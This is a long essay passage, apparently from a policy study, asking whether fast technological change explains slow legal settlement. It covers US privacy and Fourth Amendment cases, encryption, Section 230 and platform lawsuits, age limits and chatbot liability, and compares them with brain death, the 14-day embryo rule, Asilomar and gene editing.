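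Privacy law took much longer to adapt to the telephone. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal agents could tap a bootlegger's telephone without a warrant, as long as they did not enter his property. The majority thought the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, protected physical places and things but not telephone conversations. Brandeis, by then a justice, dissented. In 1934 Congress made it illegal to intercept a call and disclose what was said, and the Court soon barred wiretap evidence from federal trials. But the Justice Department decided that the law forbade interception only when it was followed by disclosure, so agents kept listening and kept the results inside the government.

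The Court reversed itself in *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case in which FBI agents had recorded a gambler through a microphone fixed to the outside of a phone booth. It held that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Judges have since asked whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Congress wrote detailed rules for wiretap warrants in 1968.

A phone call in 1967 worked much as it had in 1928, so fast-moving technology can't explain those 39 years. The justices had changed, and so had the prevailing view of what the Fourth Amendment was for. Counting from 1920, when about a third of American homes had a telephone, the question took 47 years to settle. In 1930, *Olmstead* would have seemed to settle it, much as the 1909 law seemed to settle the question of the phonograph.

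### What police may get from companies

Email put private messages on other people's computers. In the 1970s the Supreme Court had held that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they hand to a company, such as bank statements and the numbers they dial. This *third-party doctrine* could have left email almost unprotected, so Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986. Police needed a warrant to read messages stored for 180 days or less, but for older ones they could use a subpoena or a court order that required less evidence. Storage was expensive, so legislators assumed that anyone who left email on a server for six months had abandoned it.

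Twenty years later, free email services kept everything, and the statute gave the weakest protection to the largest archives. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for the contents of email of any age, and the big providers began to insist on one. The House voted 419–0 in 2016 to add that requirement to the statute. The bill died in the Senate after some members tried to attach new surveillance powers for the FBI. Hardly anyone defended the old rule, but legislators could still use its repeal to bargain for other measures.

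Mobile phones raised the question again, because a phone company's records show roughly where each customer has been. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of these records. The Court did not decide whether they need one for shorter periods.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned more precise location records. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a *geofence warrant*, which required Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google's Location History recorded a phone's position 720 times a day on average, compared with 101 times for the phone company records in *Carpenter*. It could place a phone within about twenty metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on.

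Lower-court judges had disagreed about how the Fourth Amendment applied. The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated it but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the appeals court held that there had been no search at all. The full appeals court then divided evenly on that point and upheld the result in a single sentence.

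In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that obtaining the data was a search. It rejected the government's argument that a short stretch of location data should not count and refused to apply the third-party doctrine. The 6–3 decision does not ban geofence warrants (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*). The Court also compared Location History to emails, photographs and calendars that people store with Google but reasonably regard as their own. That comparison supports the rule on email that Congress had failed to pass ten years earlier.

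By then Google had changed the service in the case. It had announced in 2023 that it would keep location histories on users' own phones instead of on its servers, so that it could no longer search them for the police. The dispute hardly applied to Google any more, but the ruling still matters for every other company that stores such data.

These three Supreme Court rulings allow a rough measurement, counting from the year when about a third of Americans, or of American households, had the device.

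| Device | In wide use | Ruling that restricted police | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1920 | 1967 (*Katz*) | 47 |
| Mobile phone | 2000 | 2018 (*Carpenter*) | 18 |
| Smartphone | 2011 | 2026 (*Chatrie*) | 15 |

As with copyright, the later cases were quicker partly because judges could build on an earlier answer. The Court applied the test from *Katz* in 2018 and again in 2026. Three cases are also very few, and a fourth question is still open. Government agencies can buy location records from data brokers, companies that collect and resell personal information, and it is not settled whether they should need a warrant. The House passed a bill in 2024 to require one, but the Senate did not.

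### Encryption

Courts can decide when police may demand a message, but a company can hand over only what it can read. With *end-to-end encryption*, only the sender and the recipient have the keys. This protects journalists, abuse victims and people who bank by phone, but also criminals, including people who share images of child abuse.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but leave the government with spare keys. Security researchers objected that criminals and foreign spies would try to steal or exploit the same keys. Hardly anyone bought the chip, a researcher found a flaw in it in 1994, and the government gave up. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock the iPhone of a dead gunman in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then found another way to unlock the phone and dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on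 whether Apple could be forced to help.

In the same year, WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for about a billion users. The company had settled the question in practice, and any later proposal to restrict encryption would mean taking it away from people who already had it.

Governments have since looked for ways to check messages before a phone encrypts them. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could order services to scan private messages for child abuse material. EU governments could not agree on it for three years. In November 2025 they backed a version without compulsory scanning, which they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. In 2023 Britain gave its regulator the power to require scanning but said it would not use that power until scanning was technically feasible. In 2025, after the British government secretly ordered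 Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers.

The arguments over encryption have barely changed in the thirty years since the Clipper chip. Nobody has found a way to let investigators read suspects' messages without making everyone's messages less secure, and people disagree about whether losing that security is worse than losing investigators' access. Technical progress could conceivably resolve the dilemma, but it has not done so yet.

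### Europe's privacy law and America's patchwork

Europe settled the main principles for commercial data early. A 1995 EU directive required organisations handling personal data to have a lawful reason, such as consent or a contract, and gave people the right to see and correct their data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, kept these principles and added fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

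The details of European privacy law are still changing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed revisions that would narrow the definition of personal data, so that a record might not count as personal for a company that cannot identify the person in it. They would also make it easier for developers to train AI on personal data without consent. The EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the narrower definition. Under a strict definition of legal settlement, even Europe has not settled the question. But the revisions concern how far the rules extend, and the principle that companies need a lawful reason to use personal data has lasted three decades.

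The United States still has no general federal privacy law. It has laws for particular kinds of data, such as medical records, and Congress can pass one quickly when its members fear for their own privacy. In 1987 a newspaper published a list of the videos that Robert Bork, a nominee to the Supreme Court, had rented. The following year Congress made it illegal to disclose such records. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, asked Congress for a broader law on online privacy.

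*Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) describes three recent attempts to pass a federal privacy law. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 won a House committee's approval by 53 votes to 2 but never reached the full House. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 also failed, although it had sponsors from both parties in both chambers. Republicans introduced the third bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026, and by September experts saw almost no chance that it would pass that year.

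All three bills faced the question of *preemption*, or whether a federal law should override state laws. The 2024 bill, for example, would have overridden an Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans that was stricter than any federal law. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that some of the earlier bills failed because members from California and other states would not give up their states' laws. Another long-running dispute is whether individuals should be able to sue companies or must rely on government enforcement.

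At a hearing in June 2026, supporters of the SECURE Data Act argued that 22 different state laws burdened companies, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Critics replied that the bill would weaken the stronger state laws and favour large technology companies. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the committee, argued against following Europe: "We're not competing with Europe to regulate. We're competing with China to innovate."

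Meanwhile, Quinlan reports that new state privacy laws take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont in 2028, while other states are adding rules on precise location, facial recognition and children's data. These laws partly settle the privacy question, but they also make it harder to settle nationally, because each one gives some officials and voters something to lose if Congress overrides it.

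The difference between Europe and the United States has also raised the question of whether companies may send Europeans' data to American servers. The EU's highest court struck down one transatlantic agreement in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, mainly because American intelligence agencies could get at the data too easily. A third agreement followed in 2023, and a lower EU court upheld it in 2025. Each side had a fairly stable answer for its own territory, but the two answers conflicted once the internet carried data between them.

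### Who answers for harmful words

The dilemma over online speech is who should be responsible when it harms someone. If only the author is liable, the victim of an anonymous lie may have no remedy. If the company that carries the words is liable too, it will probably remove anything risky, including true accusations.

In 1991 an American judge found that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter because the company had not reviewed it. In 1995 a New York court held that a rival service, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post because it moderated its message boards. Companies that tried to moderate their services therefore took on more legal risk than those that did not.

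Congress changed this within nine months. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in February 1996, provides that an online service cannot be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts, and protects the service when it removes material in good faith. In 1997 an appeals court held that this applied even after a victim had told the service about a defamatory post. Fewer than a quarter of American adults used the internet when the law passed, so Congress answered the question before the technology was in mass use.

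That answer lasted for about 25 years with few changes, and in 2010 the question looked settled. The main change came in 2018, when Congress removed the protection for services that facilitate sex trafficking.

Europe also chose a rule early, but a different one. Under a directive from 2000, a company that hosts other people's posts is liable for illegal ones only if it knows about them and fails to act promptly. The *Digital Services Act*, which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps that rule. It also requires platforms to let users report illegal content, explain why they remove a post, and offer a way to appeal. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to children and elections. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue.

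The Commission imposed the first such fine in December 2025, ordering Elon Musk's X to pay €120 million over misleading verification badges and a lack of openness about its advertising and data. American officials called European enforcement censorship, and later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Act, from entering the country. China has a third stable answer. It requires platforms to verify users' identities and remove whatever the government forbids.

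In 2020, both main candidates for US president wanted to revoke Section 230, Joe Biden because he thought it let platforms spread falsehoods and Donald Trump because he thought it let them suppress conservatives. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing certain posts, while other politicians wanted platforms to remove more. No amendment could satisfy both groups, so Congress left Section 230 unchanged.

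### Platform design on trial

Challenges to Section 230 moved to the courts. When Congress passed the law, users mostly read message boards in the order people had posted. Platforms now choose what each person sees, and lawyers argue that a company should be liable for those choices even if it didn't write the posts.

In 2021 an appeals court let parents sue Snap over a feature that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles an hour. In 2023 the Supreme Court declined to decide, in a case about YouTube, whether Section 230 covered recommendations. Another appeals court held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after the app showed her a video of a choking "challenge".

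Thousands of families, school districts and states have since sued Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok over features such as endless scrolling and notifications, which they say addict children. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that a Los Angeles jury found the two companies negligent in March 2026 and awarded a young woman that sum, and that Meta lost a separate case in New Mexico and had to pay $375 million. The Los Angeles judge refused a new trial in June and rejected the companies' Section 230 argument, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Meta told The American Bazaar (2026) that it expects to win on appeal, and Google also plans to appeal.

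In August the companies lost their bid to have the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, stop the federal lawsuits before trial. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the court found it could not hear the appeal yet, because Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Stanciuc (2026), in *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, points out that the judges did not decide whether Section 230 covers claims about addictive design.

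Defenders of Section 230 regard the ruling as a serious loss for free speech. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will find it harder to get lawsuits over users' posts dismissed early. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *section 230* pages that early dismissal was the law's main value, since a small website may not be able to afford even a case it would win. He thinks courts have weakened the law over three or four years while Congress was still debating whether to amend it. On this account, the law is changing considerably in ways that tracking statutes alone would miss.

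Four states took Meta to trial on 18 August, and the trial ended eight days later when Meta agreed to settle with 47 states. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the proposed terms, which needed a judge's approval. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent could lift. Meta would also hide like counts from these users and stop their notifications during school hours.

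Some terms depend on Meta's competitors. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block lengthens. CalMatters reports that Meta's payment would also rise from a little over $12 billion to $17 billion if other companies settle related claims. A platform that restricts teenagers on its own may lose them to a rival, which is one reason companies did not adopt such limits years ago.

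Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company put profit ahead of safety. He said Meta earns nothing from people who have put the app down. Even the full $17 billion, spread over ten years, would average less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

The settlement could change how most American teenagers use Instagram, although neither Congress nor an appeals court has decided that platforms must work this way.

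### Age limits

The rest of the Communications Decency Act made it a crime to show indecent material to minors online. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1997 because it would also have kept adults from lawful speech. Congress passed a narrower law in 1998, and in 2004 the Court upheld an order blocking it. But in 2025 the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to check their visitors' ages. The majority stressed how much the internet had changed since the earlier cases, now that most teenagers carry smartphones.

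The usual minimum age of 13 for social media came about almost by accident. A 1998 American law, passed six years before Facebook existed, required websites to get a parent's permission before collecting data from children under 13. Many companies found it easier to ban those children, and the age limit became standard in much of the world.

Australia has since set the minimum age for social media accounts at 16. Its parliament passed the law in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it, and it took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube must take reasonable steps to keep younger children from having accounts, even with a parent's permission, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Denmark and Malaysia announced plans for similar limits before the Australian law took effect. Opponents have challenged the Australian law in the country's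 High Court, arguing that it restricts young people's political communication.

The US House passed a package of children's safety bills in June 2026, but the Senate has a competing measure. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) identifies the main difference as a "duty of care", an obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to young users. Researchers also disagree about how much harm social media does, so the dispute is partly about evidence.

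Age limits also bring the two dilemmas into conflict. A platform can't find out which users are children without checking everyone, and the checks may require an identity document or a face scan. Joe Mullin argues in Techdirt's *kosa* pages that the House package would push services into verifying all their users, although one part of it disclaims any such requirement. He also argues that it would add new rules on encrypted messages. A law that protects children from one kind of harm could therefore reopen the question of how much a company may know about adults.

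### Chatbots

Section 230 protects a company from liability for what another person wrote. But a chatbot's answer may not have been written by another person, so many lawyers doubt that the law covers chatbots. The law's two original sponsors have said they did not intend it to cover generative AI.

Companies can still argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept the First Amendment argument at an early stage of the lawsuit. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no appeals ruling.

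Several state governments then sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT was less safe than the company had claimed, especially for children.

In these suits, as in those against Meta, states accuse a company of misleading the public about a product that harms young people, and they have not waited for Congress to write a new law. States sued Meta over Instagram thirteen years after the app appeared, but the first state suits against OpenAI came less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. Experience from the Meta cases probably helped states act sooner. But suing early does not guarantee that the issue will be settled early, and nobody yet knows how courts will divide responsibility between a chatbot's maker and its user.

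### Whether speed kept these questions open

If speed were the main cause, we would expect questions to keep changing before anyone could answer them, and countries that faced the same technology at the same time to have had the same trouble. The table applies both tests to the main open questions and gives the year each first became a public dispute.

| Question open in December 2026 | Since | Main reason it is open | Did speed matter? |
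|---|---|---|---|
| Police access to stored personal data | 1986 | Each new kind of record has needed its own ruling | Yes |
| Access to encrypted messages | 1993 | Conflict between security and investigation | Hardly |
| Platform liability | 1995 | Commercial interests, and opposite views of moderation | Partly |
| Age limits | 1996 | Conflict between protecting children and free access | Partly |
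| General US privacy law | 2000 | Preemption, lawsuits and commercial interests | Slightly |
| Data transfers from Europe to the United States | 2000 | Differences between jurisdictions | Hardly |
| Harm from chatbots | 2022 | Courts have had little time | Too early to tell |

The last column reflects judgements that others might make differently. The clearest evidence against speed as the explanation is the lack of a general privacy law in the United States. Europe had one in 1995, before most of its citizens were online, and American legislators are deadlocked over preemption and the right to sue, neither of which depends on any recent invention. Encryption also fails the first test, since the choice is much the same as it was in 1993.

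The speed of technological change did matter for police access. The 1986 rule on email became outdated because storage got cheap, and *Carpenter* left open questions that smartphones had already made pressing. Speed also mattered for platform liability, since legislators in 1996 could not have considered personalised feeds. There, though, the problem was that they set a rule early and then did not revise it. Collingridge would have expected the early rule to be poorly informed and hard to revise later.

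Some evidence also suggests that new questions delay older ones, as the model of limited attention predicts. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the privacy bill would not pass in 2026, partly because Congress had few working days left and other priorities, including "emerging technology issues like catastrophic AI risk". But Saunders mentioned the economy, immigration and national security, which would compete for time however fast technology moved.

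Europe, China and the United States have had the same technology but have kept different rules on speech for decades, because they disagree about what the rules are for. Ogburn and Marchant both treated delay as a failure to adjust, which suggests that an adjustment is available, and this history only partly fits that view. When people disagree about the purpose of the rules, a faster legislature would mostly reach a stalemate sooner, or quickly adopt the rules favored by whichever side was in power.

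This is a good reason to doubt that acceleration has made individual questions slower to settle, but the backlog could still grow. Six of the seven questions in the table are at least 26 years old and remain open, and a new technology has now added the seventh. If conflicts of value last for decades regardless of the speed of invention, then by Little's law more of them will be open at once when new ones arrive faster.

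The table can't show how often that happens, because it includes only questions that are still open. The United States passed a law in 1999 on registering other companies' names as web addresses and one in 2000 on electronic signatures, and few people have argued about either issue since. Both were mainly practical problems, and people largely agreed on what a good outcome would be.

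## Comparison cases: medical and biological technologies

Medicine and biology have raised questions that divide people at least as deeply as encryption or online speech, such as when a person is dead and whether to allow experiments on human embryos. Some still received a legal answer within fifteen years. If societies can sometimes settle hard moral questions that quickly, the delays in settling questions about the internet may be due more to circumstances than to a fixed limit on how fast people can deliberate.

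### Brain death

Until the mid-twentieth century, when a person's brain or heart stopped working, the other soon stopped too. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) explains how mechanical ventilators changed this by allowing a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently failed. Doctors had no accepted way to stop treating such patients. Transplant surgeons also had a problem, because a heart deteriorates quickly once it stops, but taking a beating heart from a living person would be killing.

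The question became urgent in December 1967, when Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in Cape Town. By August 1968 a Harvard committee under the anaesthetist Henry Beecher had proposed treating patients in an irreversible coma as dead. Its criteria included no brain-stem reflexes, no breathing without a ventilator, and a flat recording of the brain's electrical activity. The committee gave mainly practical reasons, namely the burden on patients and families and the cost of their care.

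The law took longer. In May 1968 surgeons in Virginia removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a severe brain haemorrhage, about twenty hours after he arrived at the hospital and without his family's consent. The family sued for wrongful death and lost in 1972, in the first American case to accept loss of brain function as death. Kansas had passed the first brain death statute in 1970, at the request of a transplant programme. Other states adopted various models, so a patient could in principle be legally dead in one state but not in another. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, published the Uniform Determination of Death Act in 1980, and a presidential commission endorsed it in 1981. According to *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, all fifty states now use this standard with some variations,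 such as New Jersey's religious opt-out.

The presidential commission won broad support by avoiding the philosophical dispute. Some doctors thought a patient was dead only if the whole brain had been physically destroyed. The philosopher Robert Veatch thought permanent loss of consciousness was enough, even in someone who could still breathe. The Act took a middle position, requiring "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". It also kept the traditional standard, based on heartbeat and breathing, without explaining how the two standards were related. The neurologist James Bernat objected that a definition of death had to work in every case, not just in most.

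Forty years later, the gap that worried Bernat had become a practical problem. The usual tests do not cover every brain function, and some patients who meet the criteria still release hormones from the brain. In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission convened a committee to consider revising the Act and invited more than 100 experts to take part. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes proposals that ranged from ignoring hormone release to abandoning the concept of brain death. A survey reported by NYU Langone found that patient advocacy groups wanted doctors to get a family's consent before turning off the ventilator, and that medical organisations opposed this requirement. Scientific American reports that the commission paused the work indefinitely in autumn 2023 because it doubted that states would widely adopt any revision.

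Some members were content with that. OPB's *Debate simmers over when doctors should declare brain death* (2024) quotes one of them, Peter Langrock, as saying of the existing Act, "It's working." Hospitals could carry on as before if the revision failed. In the 1970s, surgeons without a brain death law risked lawsuits and perhaps murder charges, so doctors and legislators had more reason to accept an imperfect text.

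Japan had the same technology but took much longer. After the country's first heart transplant in 1968, prosecutors investigated the surgeon, Juro Wada, over whether the donor had really been dead. They never charged him, but the affair damaged public trust in transplant doctors. Japan did not allow surgeons to take organs from brain-dead donors until 1997.

### IVF and the 14-day rule

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. IVF often produced more embryos than doctors could transfer to the womb, and scientists wanted to study the rest. In 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend a policy. The committee's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) described a feeling that "events were moving too fast for their implications to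 be assimilated".

Opponents of research held that an embryo had the same right to life as a child. At the other extreme, some people saw only a collection of cells with no claim to protection. The committee declined to say when an embryo becomes a person and asked instead how people ought to treat it. It concluded that the embryo deserved some legal protection, though less than a child, and most members thought this was compatible with research up to a limit. The evidence it received offered several:

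| Latest day for research | Stage of development | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fertilisation | Opponents of all embryo research |
| About 6 | Implantation begins | Some groups that gave evidence |
| About 11 to 13 | Implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| 14 | Just before the primitive streak | British Medical Association |
| 17 | Early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
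| 22 to 23 | Neural tube begins to close | Some who thought only the capacity for pain mattered |

The committee chose 14 days. It admitted that development is continuous, with no single biological cut-off, but thought "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". *A 14-day limit for bioethics* (Cavaliere, 2017) attributes the argument for this particular day to Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee. The *primitive streak*, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears at about day 15. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is arguably not yet one individual. An American advisory board had proposed the same limit in 1979.

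People on both sides called the 14-day limit arbitrary, because nothing of obvious moral importance separates an embryo of 13 days from one of 15. Supporters of research concluded that there should be no limit, while opponents concluded that there should be no research. Cavaliere answers that the committee's task was to find a rule that people with incompatible views could live with, not the most consistent moral position. Only nine of the committee's sixteen members supported its recommendation to allow both embryo research and the creation of embryos for it. Three opposed all embryo research, and four more opposed creating embryos for that purpose.

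The compromise then nearly failed in Parliament. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give initial approval to Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, according to Hansard, the official record of debates, but the bill ran out of time. That year two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority, while scientists and patients campaigned for research to continue. In April 1990, days before the decisive vote, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested for inherited disease. MPs rejected a ban by a majority of 171, according to The Christian Institute's *Embryo Experiments 1990 vote*. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to keep an embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days and required a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA).

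Parliament could move faster when it agreed. It banned commercial surrogacy agencies in 1985, within a year of the Warnock report, and an MP recalled in Hansard that the decision was unanimous. If it had decided on embryo research as quickly, it would probably have banned that too. Five more years of argument seem to have changed the outcome, although turnout also matters, since only about 300 MPs voted on embryo research in 1985, compared with about 560 in 1990.

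The rule was also easy to accept in 1990, because scientists could not keep embryos alive in the laboratory for more than about a week. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States grew them for 12 to 13 days, and calls to extend the limit soon followed. In December 2026, after an 18-month review, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British body, recommended raising the limit to 30 days. Researchers could then study the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, and perhaps learn more about miscarriage. They would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce it. The review also considered 56 days, but the public supported that less, according to the Chinese news report *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026). Parliament has not decided whether to change the law.

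In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, suggests that the 14-day rule may have been "no more than a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept" rather than a moral constraint. She points out that scientists accepted the limit while they could not reach it and asked for a new one as soon as they could reach it. She describes the timing fairly, but the rule did eventually constrain researchers. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* notes that both teams in 2016 ended their experiments by day 14 to respect the rule, although the American team had no legal obligation to do so.

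The United States never reached a comparable settlement. The government let its advisory board lapse in 1980 without acting on the board's report. A second federal panel backed the 14-day limit in 1994, and Congress responded by banning federal money for research that destroys embryos. Private laboratories and clinics carried on with no national limit. In February 2024, in a case about embryos a hospital patient had dropped, Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos were children under an 1872 law on the wrongful death of minors. Several clinics suspended IVF. Less than three weeks after the ruling, the state legislature gave clinics legal immunity but did not say whether an embryo was a child, leaving that question open in the United States 46 years after Louise Brown's birth.

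### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 researchers could transfer genes from other species into bacteria. *A Controversy On Tape* lists three questions that nobody could answer with confidence: whether the altered organisms would endanger public health, whether it was wrong to move genes between species, and whether the technique would lead to the genetic engineering of human beings.

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments, and they complied. About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk. In June 1976, within two years of the letter, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of US biomedical research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

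Asilomar was so quick partly because it dealt with safety and left the ethical questions aside. The organisers kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda. They knew about the wider concerns, since an earlier meeting at the same place had discussed social and ethical implications (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that many members of the public saw recombinant DNA as a step towards redesigning human beings, which was already intensely debated. Critics have complained ever since that the scientists treated the question they were best equipped to answer as the whole problem. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, thinks that Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, would have given participants a better understanding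 of that threat if he had been on the guest list.

The narrow agenda has a good defence. Laboratory experience could resolve the safety question, but not whether people should alter their descendants. NIH began to relax its rules in 1978 as the feared accidents failed to happen. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules in the Boston area, which grew out of the same debate, enabled the biotechnology industry instead of holding it back. If everyone had waited for agreement on human genetic engineering, treatments such as insulin made in bacteria might have come much later.

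But the settlement covered little beyond the laboratory. When companies began selling genetically modified crops in the 1990s, European governments stopped approving new ones for several years, and in 2025 they were still negotiating rules for gene-edited plants.

### Heritable genome editing

The question of altering future generations returned with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool developed in 2012. Here the law came first. A Council of Europe convention prohibited heritable changes to the human genome in 1997, and since late 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

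In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited as embryos to try to make them immune to HIV. A third child followed. Scientists objected that the technique was too new for human reproduction and that the change was an enhancement rather than a treatment, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025). A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. No other births from edited embryos are known, according to Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby*.

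The prohibition has so far held, but support for it is weakening. Some observers think the Trump administration might loosen the American rules, given its dislike of regulation and its support for IVF (Michigan Public, 2025). The American ban is also fragile because Congress has to renew it every year as part of the budget. Cathy Tie, who founded the company Origin Genomics, wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). She hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws to get around federal prohibitions, according to *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group critical of such companies. Another start-up, Preventive, has looked for places with looser rules, including the United Arab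 Emirates.

Moral agreement that depends on a technical obstacle may end when the obstacle is removed. In 2018, some people opposed He Jiankui's experiment because it was unsafe, and others because they think nobody should choose a descendant's genes. Both groups could support the same ban while gene editing was dangerous, but the first may change sides as it becomes safer. Similarly, people who wanted embryo research could accept the 14-day rule while nobody could grow an embryo that long.

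In October 2026, the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross and a co-author called for scientific and ethical standards, backed by international oversight, before heritable gene editing moves towards clinical use (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026). International oversight would be important because one country with permissive rules could be enough for a company to proceed.

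### How fast these settlements were

The table counts from the first use of each technology to the first broad legal answer:

| Question | First use | Legal answer | Deciding body | Years | Reopened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain death, United States | 1967 | 1981 | Uniform Law Commission and a presidential commission, then state legislatures | 14 | 2020s |
| Embryo research, Britain | 1978 | 1990 | Parliament, after the Warnock report | 12 | 2016 |
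| Safety of recombinant DNA, United States | 1973 | 1976 | NIH, after Asilomar | 3 | 1978, to relax the rules |
| Implanting edited embryos, China | 2018 | 2021 | National legislature | 3 | No |

These times are shorter than those for most of the internet's disputes over privacy and speech, but not clearly shorter than the eight to seventeen years for its copyright disputes. The copyright figures, however, are counted from the start of mass use. IVF was still rare in 1990, so Britain settled the question of embryo research before the technology reached that point.

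The start dates are open to dispute, as they were for copyright. French doctors described brain death in 1959, and counting from then adds eight years to the time it took to settle. The end dates are also uncertain. Britain widened the permitted purposes of embryo research around the end of 2000 and revised the whole Act in 2008. If the last significant change marks settlement, embryo research took at least thirty years to settle, and a new 30-day limit would bring the total close to fifty.

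The earlier settlements had value even though they were reopened. The brain death standard has been in force for more than four decades and the 14-day rule for more than three, and in that time doctors transplanted organs and scientists studied embryos under rules that most people accepted. But these settlements were legal and left the moral disagreement unresolved, so people could still make the old arguments when circumstances changed.

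The four cases were also selected from well-known successes, so they can suggest what helps a society settle a moral question, but not how often societies succeed. A list that included abortion and genetically modified crops would make societies look much slower to settle moral questions about biology. Abortion involves urgent medical decisions and licensed practitioners, yet the US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to it in 1973 and withdrew it in 2022.

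### What helped

Eleven scientists could bring about a moratorium in 1974 because a few laboratories did nearly all the relevant work, and some of the people who signed the letter would otherwise have done the experiments. A small field also makes violations easier to notice, though He's experiment showed that it does not prevent them.

British embryo researchers need a licence, and American molecular biologists needed NIH grants, through which the federal government controlled recombinant DNA research. When the government refused to fund American embryo research, it gave up this means of control, and private clinics grew up outside its rules.

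In each case, the decision was urgent because people who wanted the technology had something to lose if the question stayed open. A surgeon has to know whether a donor is dead before removing a heart. In 1974, recombinant DNA researchers created the urgency themselves by stopping work until they agreed on precautions. Embryo research was lawful in Britain throughout the 1980s, so the pressure there came from the threat of a ban.

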